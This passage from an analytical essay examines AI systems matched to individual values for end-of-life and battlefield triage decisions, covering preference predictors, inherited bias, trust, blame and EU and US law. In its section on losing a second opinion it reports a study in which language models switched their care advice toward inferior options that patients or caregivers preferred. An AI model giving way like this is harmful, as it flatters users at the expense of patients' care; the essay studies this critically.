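Results like these led to proposals for a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that infers a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first one built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers built three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the person's partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

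Language models seem to do about as well. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices with about 70% accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

An accurate prediction may still be the wrong basis for a decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that predictions based on age, race or income threaten a patient's autonomy, because her treatment should reflect her own values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) had proposed meeting this objection by fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the individual patient.

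*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) replies to critics of personalised preference predictors. It concedes that the team has not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, and that nobody can fully validate such a predictor. An incapacitated patient can't confirm the answer, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. The paper suggests testing predictors and surrogates on the same imagined cases, and also on people who are about to lose capacity. This would at least show which is more accurate, but it wouldn't solve the problem of changing preferences. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

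*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to delegation, in which fifteen people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, trained an AI agent to speak for them. They told it which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. Each time, they first said whether they would want CPR, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

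Participants said they agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but this overstates how well the agent predicted their wishes. Their own choices, made beforehand, matched its recommendation in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine cases where they agreed, they had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the recommendation. The published choices show that giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75. That comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because nobody knew the most popular answers in advance, but the personal details don't seem to have improved its predictions much.

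One participant chose CPR in most scenarios even though she doubted that it works, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A system using a profile of only her views on pain and survival would probably have predicted her choices wrongly.

Even a perfect prediction of a patient's preferences would need someone to act on it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a hospital study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. Relatives may not want to follow a prediction either. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided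 according to the patient's best interests.

Patients who can still take part in decisions should speak for themselves. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that inferred preferences must never replace what these patients say they want, since old records and digital traces may not reflect their current wishes.

### Copying faults as well as values

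A system that matches a person's decisions can also copy that person's prejudices. Examples from McVay and colleagues' study are merit focus, which ranks patients by blame, and affiliation focus, which ranks them by closeness to the medic's own unit.

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in its legal casebook that nationality is not such a reason. Having started the fight and belonging to the medic's unit are not urgent medical reasons either. These two facts may well influence a medic, and researchers can reasonably measure how strongly. But a wartime system that acted on those parts of her profile would break the rule.

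The law forbids medical staff to act on bias about two of the four attributes in the trust study, so some of their preference for aligned systems may have been a preference for systems that shared that bias.

The usual reply is to decide first which options are permissible, and have the system match the person's judgement only among those. This is in line with Cohn and colleagues' view that medical doctrine should set limits. Such limits would have stopped the system that Adams and colleagues tested from treating a soldier from its own side first when the rules required neutrality.

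But removing forbidden options isn't enough, because the same option can be permissible for one reason and forbidden for another. Suppose two soldiers have equally urgent wounds and one belongs to the medic's unit. She is allowed to treat either first. If a system matched to her tendency to favor her own unit faced 100 such pairs, it could choose her comrade every time without any single choice looking wrong.

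Engineers therefore need to remove the forbidden attribute from the profile as well, and withhold each casualty's unit from the data. They can check for remaining bias by swapping the two soldiers' units without changing their wounds.

The Geneva rule probably leaves medics free to disagree about A and B, because military triage has long treated a casualty's chance of survival as a medical consideration. Quality of life is harder to classify. A forecast of how well a patient will function is medical, but a medic who always prefers the patient likely to recover fully may be discriminating against disabled people. Somebody has to decide whether a system may copy that preference, and competent people will disagree about that too. The reply therefore narrows the choice of whose judgement to follow but doesn't remove it.

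### Losing a second opinion

A system that always agrees with a medic can't stop her from making a mistake, as a colleague who disagrees with her might. Language models already tend to defer to their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models on 112 cases about the care of older people. The models advised either a patient or a caregiver, who was neutral or stated a preference for an inferior option. By the fifth turn of the conversation, the models had switched their advice in 14.5% of cases when the patient was neutral and 45.3% when the patient preferred the inferior option. The figures for caregivers were almost the same, at 15.2% and 44.7%.

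The models gave way about equally to patients and caregivers, which is worrying in itself. A patient's preference about her own care deserves weight even if others think it unwise, but a caregiver's preference may conflict with what the patient wants. Respect for the patient's right to choose therefore doesn't seem to explain why the models gave way.

A system can match a user's measured priorities without being sycophantic. A sycophantic model follows what the user says at the moment, while an aligned system could hold a tired medic to the priorities she expressed when rested. The aligned system can also check her facts better than a system with different priorities, provided that engineers train its survival forecasts on real outcomes and not on her choices.

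Suppose a medic and a system each get the facts wrong in 10 of 100 two-option cases, independently of each other, and each factual error flips a choice. If they share the same priorities, they will disagree in 18 cases, and the medic will be wrong about the facts in 9 of them. If the system's priorities also differ from hers in 30% of cases, they will disagree in about 37 cases, and she will be wrong about the facts in only about 7 of them. She would have to review about twice as many disagreements to find fewer of her own errors.

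This benefit depends on her seeing the disagreement. When the system acts off the loop, she doesn't make a choice to compare with its own. If she sees its recommendation before deciding, she may adopt it, as clinicians sometimes do with wrong advice. Having her choose first, as Sim and colleagues did with their participants, avoids that problem but saves her less time.

A matched system also can't serve as a check on her values, because it shares them. Dissent can be valuable even when it doesn't reveal a right answer. In Sim and colleagues' study, participants accepted the agent's view in 9 of the 19 cases where it had contradicted their choice. The study can't show whether this was useful reflection or undue influence, but the recommendation evidently made some people reconsider. Another participant complained that the agent was "very agreeable" and said a more critical one would have helped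 him break down the scenarios.

Running the same case with several permissible profiles can preserve some dissent. If systems that favour the worst-off, the casualty most likely to survive and the greatest number of survivors all choose the same casualty, the medic can delegate with less worry about whose priorities she is using. If they disagree, the case can go to her when there is time. Their agreement would be a weak check on the facts unless the systems used separate forecasts.

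### When is the trust deserved?

People often trust someone who seems to share their values, but this only shows that the resemblance is persuasive. A better standard, from DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), is AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The experiments on attribute matching mostly address whether people are willing to trust an AI, rather than whether they would be foolish to do so.

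A medic's trust is deserved only if the system estimates the casualties' chances well and keeps following her priorities in cases unlike those in the test. Those priorities must also be legal, and she would have to endorse them on reflection. A high trust rating doesn't guarantee any of this, but researchers can test most of it.

They could also test whether trust responds to these qualities by showing medics four systems, with good or bad survival forecasts and with priorities that either matched the medics' own or didn't, along with each system's record on past patients. If medics preferred a matched system with bad forecasts to a mismatched one with good forecasts, even when the bad forecasts were causing many deaths, similarity would be misleading them.

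Trust also depends on things that have little to do with whether a system deserves it. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four experiments in which trust in a system's creator carried over to the system more strongly when the creator could steer it, and less when the user could steer it or it was more autonomous. So a medic who controls her own profile may rely less on the developer's reputation. That is sensible for the priorities in her profile, but the developer still builds the forecasts.

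The casualties also have to trust the system, and its agreement with the medic gives them no reason to. Casualty A gains nothing from knowing that the medic would also have left him until last. He has better reason to accept the decision if the priorities were public beforehand, if they applied equally to everyone, and if someone will investigate when things go wrong. In the opinion paper *Not someone, but something*, Beger (2025) similarly argues that trust in medical AI should rest on careful design, responsible use and clear moral responsibility, not on imitating human empathy or intuition.

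### Who is answerable?

When a matched system decides off the loop, the medic whose judgement it matches hasn't seen the casualty or made the decision. That weakens the case for holding her responsible, even when the system chooses as she would have chosen. If it matches her in 85% of contested cases, it does something she would have rejected in the other 15%. An expert who lent her profile to a system for other people to use is even further from the decision.

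It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they controlled. The medic or commander answers for delegating this kind of decision to this system in these conditions. The developer answers for the system's forecasts and for how faithfully it follows a profile, and whoever approved the profile answers for its contents. In war, the duty to care for the wounded falls on the party that holds them, so a state can't escape that duty by blaming the software.

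This division works only if the medic was free to refuse. Sara Gerke, a legal scholar whom Proto interviewed, asked whether people who use such a tool would have to follow its decisions even when they disagree. If so, much of the responsibility moves to whoever ordered them to follow it. If they may override the tool, they can be asked to defend letting a decision stand, though hardly when they had no time to look at the casualty.

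Experimental evidence suggests that people can shift blame by delegating. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one participant either chose between a fair and an unfair division of money or left the choice to someone else. People who lost out could then pay to punish the others. When a delegate chose the unfair division, they mainly punished the delegate rather than the person who had delegated. Sim and colleagues also cite research in which people were more likely to delegate choices that could have bad consequences, and suggest that avoiding blame may be the reason. This fits Hüholt and Szech's view that people hand moral choices to an AI partly to shed responsibility.

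The delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment was a person whom others could punish. An AI system can't be punished in the same way, so if people blame it instead of the commander, nobody is punished. Matching the system to her judgement might make this less likely, since she can't easily disown a decision that followed her own profile. But it might also give her the new excuse that the test measured her badly.

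Relief from blame isn't always bad. Some participants in Sim and colleagues' study hoped an agent would spare their children from deciding whether a parent should live or die. A daughter who follows her mother's recorded wishes has done nothing she needs to answer for. But a commander who uses a system so that she won't have to explain who died is avoiding part of her job.

### What the law requires

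The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

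The Act doesn't require a person to approve every triage decision, so an arrangement with a human on the loop could comply. A system that nobody could monitor or stop probably wouldn't comply, no matter whose priorities it followed, because the duty concerns what people can do while the system is running.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could use a triage system off the loop without breaching the Act, although the Geneva rule would still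 apply. A civilian hospital could not rely on this exemption.

In the United States, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. It also must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, so a triage system that reads a casualty's heart trace might not qualify.

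A system that acts on its own doesn't qualify for the exemption from the FDA's device rules, because it gives a professional no recommendation to review. A system that only advises may not qualify either, if the professional has too little time to examine its reasons. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it would generally not enforce those rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. That policy doesn't cover contested decisions, where competent clinicians would defend more than one option.

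Software that counts as a medical device can legally operate autonomously. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The agency could compare the software's results with expert readings of the same eyes, but it would have no such reference for a triage system's priorities.
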